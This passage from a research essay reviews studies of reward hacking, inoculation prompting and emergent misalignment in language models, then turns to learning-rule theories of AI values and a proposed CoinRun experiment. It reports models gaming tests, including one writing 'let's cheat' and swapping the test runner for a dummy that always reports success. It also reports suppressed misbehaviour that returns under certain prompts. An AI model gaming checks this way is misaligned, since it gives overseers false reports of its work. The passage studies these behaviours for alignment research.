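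They found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts, and some of these prompts were associated with the most misconduct on two tests. In a discussion of the work, they agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide margins of error made these results hard to interpret. The results are weaker evidence against the method than they first appear, but they aren't a replication either.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b (which Golechha and colleagues had also used) on more varied coding tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and sometimes replaced the test-running program with a dummy that always reported success. But both models showed almost no wider misconduct on Anthropic's tests, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Warning the models during training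 that cheating was a sign of a misaligned model did not make them worse in other ways.

The same two models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on harmful examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a set of tricks instead of becoming general cheaters, perhaps because the tasks were varied or because the models had not read invented documents about hacking. They do not rule out that their training was too weak. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an intermediate case. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but an internal feature linked to a toxic persona was more active in it than in a comparison model.

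### Removed or only hidden

Researchers also disagree about what an inoculation prompt does to a model. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke point out that if a fixed prompt is used in training but not in testing, the model may show what it learned only in contexts that include the prompt. A drop in bad behavior may therefore come from the change of context rather than the prompt's meaning. When they varied the wording during training, both the good habit and the bad one spread better to new contexts. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt didn't work, which is evidence that meaning matters too, at least for insecure code.

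Inoculated models often remain able to produce the unwanted behavior. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained with a prompt of this kind cheated almost every time the prompt was present and almost never when it was absent. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misconduct in an inoculated model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts best at reviving a suppressed behavior put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training, although this evidence is only correlational.

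Finding a prompt that works can also be hard. Another paper with the short title *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, proposes choosing the prompt that best brings out the unwanted behavior in the model before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often fail to bring it out, possibly because the original model refuses harmful requests.

This result makes a model's values harder to determine. A model that misbehaves only after certain prompts has different values from one that never misbehaves, but both would get the same score on a test that uses only ordinary prompts.

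### What a learning rule does settle

A defender of brain-based value theories can accept all this and reply that a learning rule still excludes many outcomes. In the coin game, no choice of learning rates makes the learner value monsters if monsters never come before a reward. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about goal misgeneralization. A learner that earned high reward in training must be pursuing something that went together with reward there.

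The learning rule also determines how values should vary with experience. For example, in the version of blocking where the added light comes on before the noise, the light gains almost no value under the Rescorla–Wagner rule but takes over the whole prediction under the TD rule. Two learners with the same experience but different rules would therefore come to fear different things.

The training method seems to matter for language models as well. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that GRPO with a language model as the judge caused stronger misalignment than imitation training on the same number of samples, once the GRPO models had been given help getting started. Jose and Stastny's results also fit what one would expect from GRPO, whose updates almost stop once every answer in a group is a successful cheat. From that point on, misconduct stayed level in the models that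 had read the documents. A policy gradient with no baseline would have kept strengthening the cheating and anything else that tended to accompany it.

This reply is good, but it makes the theories conditional. They can predict that if a learner has a particular learning rule, set of rewards and history, it will tend to value one thing over another. Such predictions are useful, and researchers could test them.

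A test would need a way to measure values, and the field has rarely specified one. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on people's preferences instead. Langosco and colleagues offer a more exact approach. They consider many possible reward functions $R$ and ask how well each would explain the path a learner took:

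$p(R \mid \text{path}) \propto p(\text{path} \mid R)\,p(R)$

Here $p(R)$ is how plausible each reward function seemed beforehand. In a small grid world, a related calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a learner heading for the goal's old location was pursuing some goal, and 0.07 that a learner that got stuck was doing so. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, where researchers would have to rely on well-chosen situations instead.

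The theorist would also have to write down the forecast before seeing the results, and compare it with a forecast by someone who knew nothing about brains but had a list of everything that was correlated with reward in training. If the second forecast were just as accurate, the theory of the brain would have added nothing. The theorist would also need several runs with different random seeds, given the gap between 65% and 39%.

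CoinRun would be a convenient place to start because Langosco and colleagues have published their code and modified levels. One group of networks could first play levels with a coin but no wall, while a second group played levels with a wall but no coin and was rewarded for reaching the wall. Both groups would then play levels with the coin beside the wall, and be tested on levels with the two far apart. If the networks learn as the Rescorla–Wagner rule describes, the first group should run to the coin and the second to the wall. If each cue had its own error, networks in both groups would learn high predictions for both cues, and the order would matter much less. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with a different training method, such as one that uses a group average in place of a critic, to see how much of the result depends on the rule.
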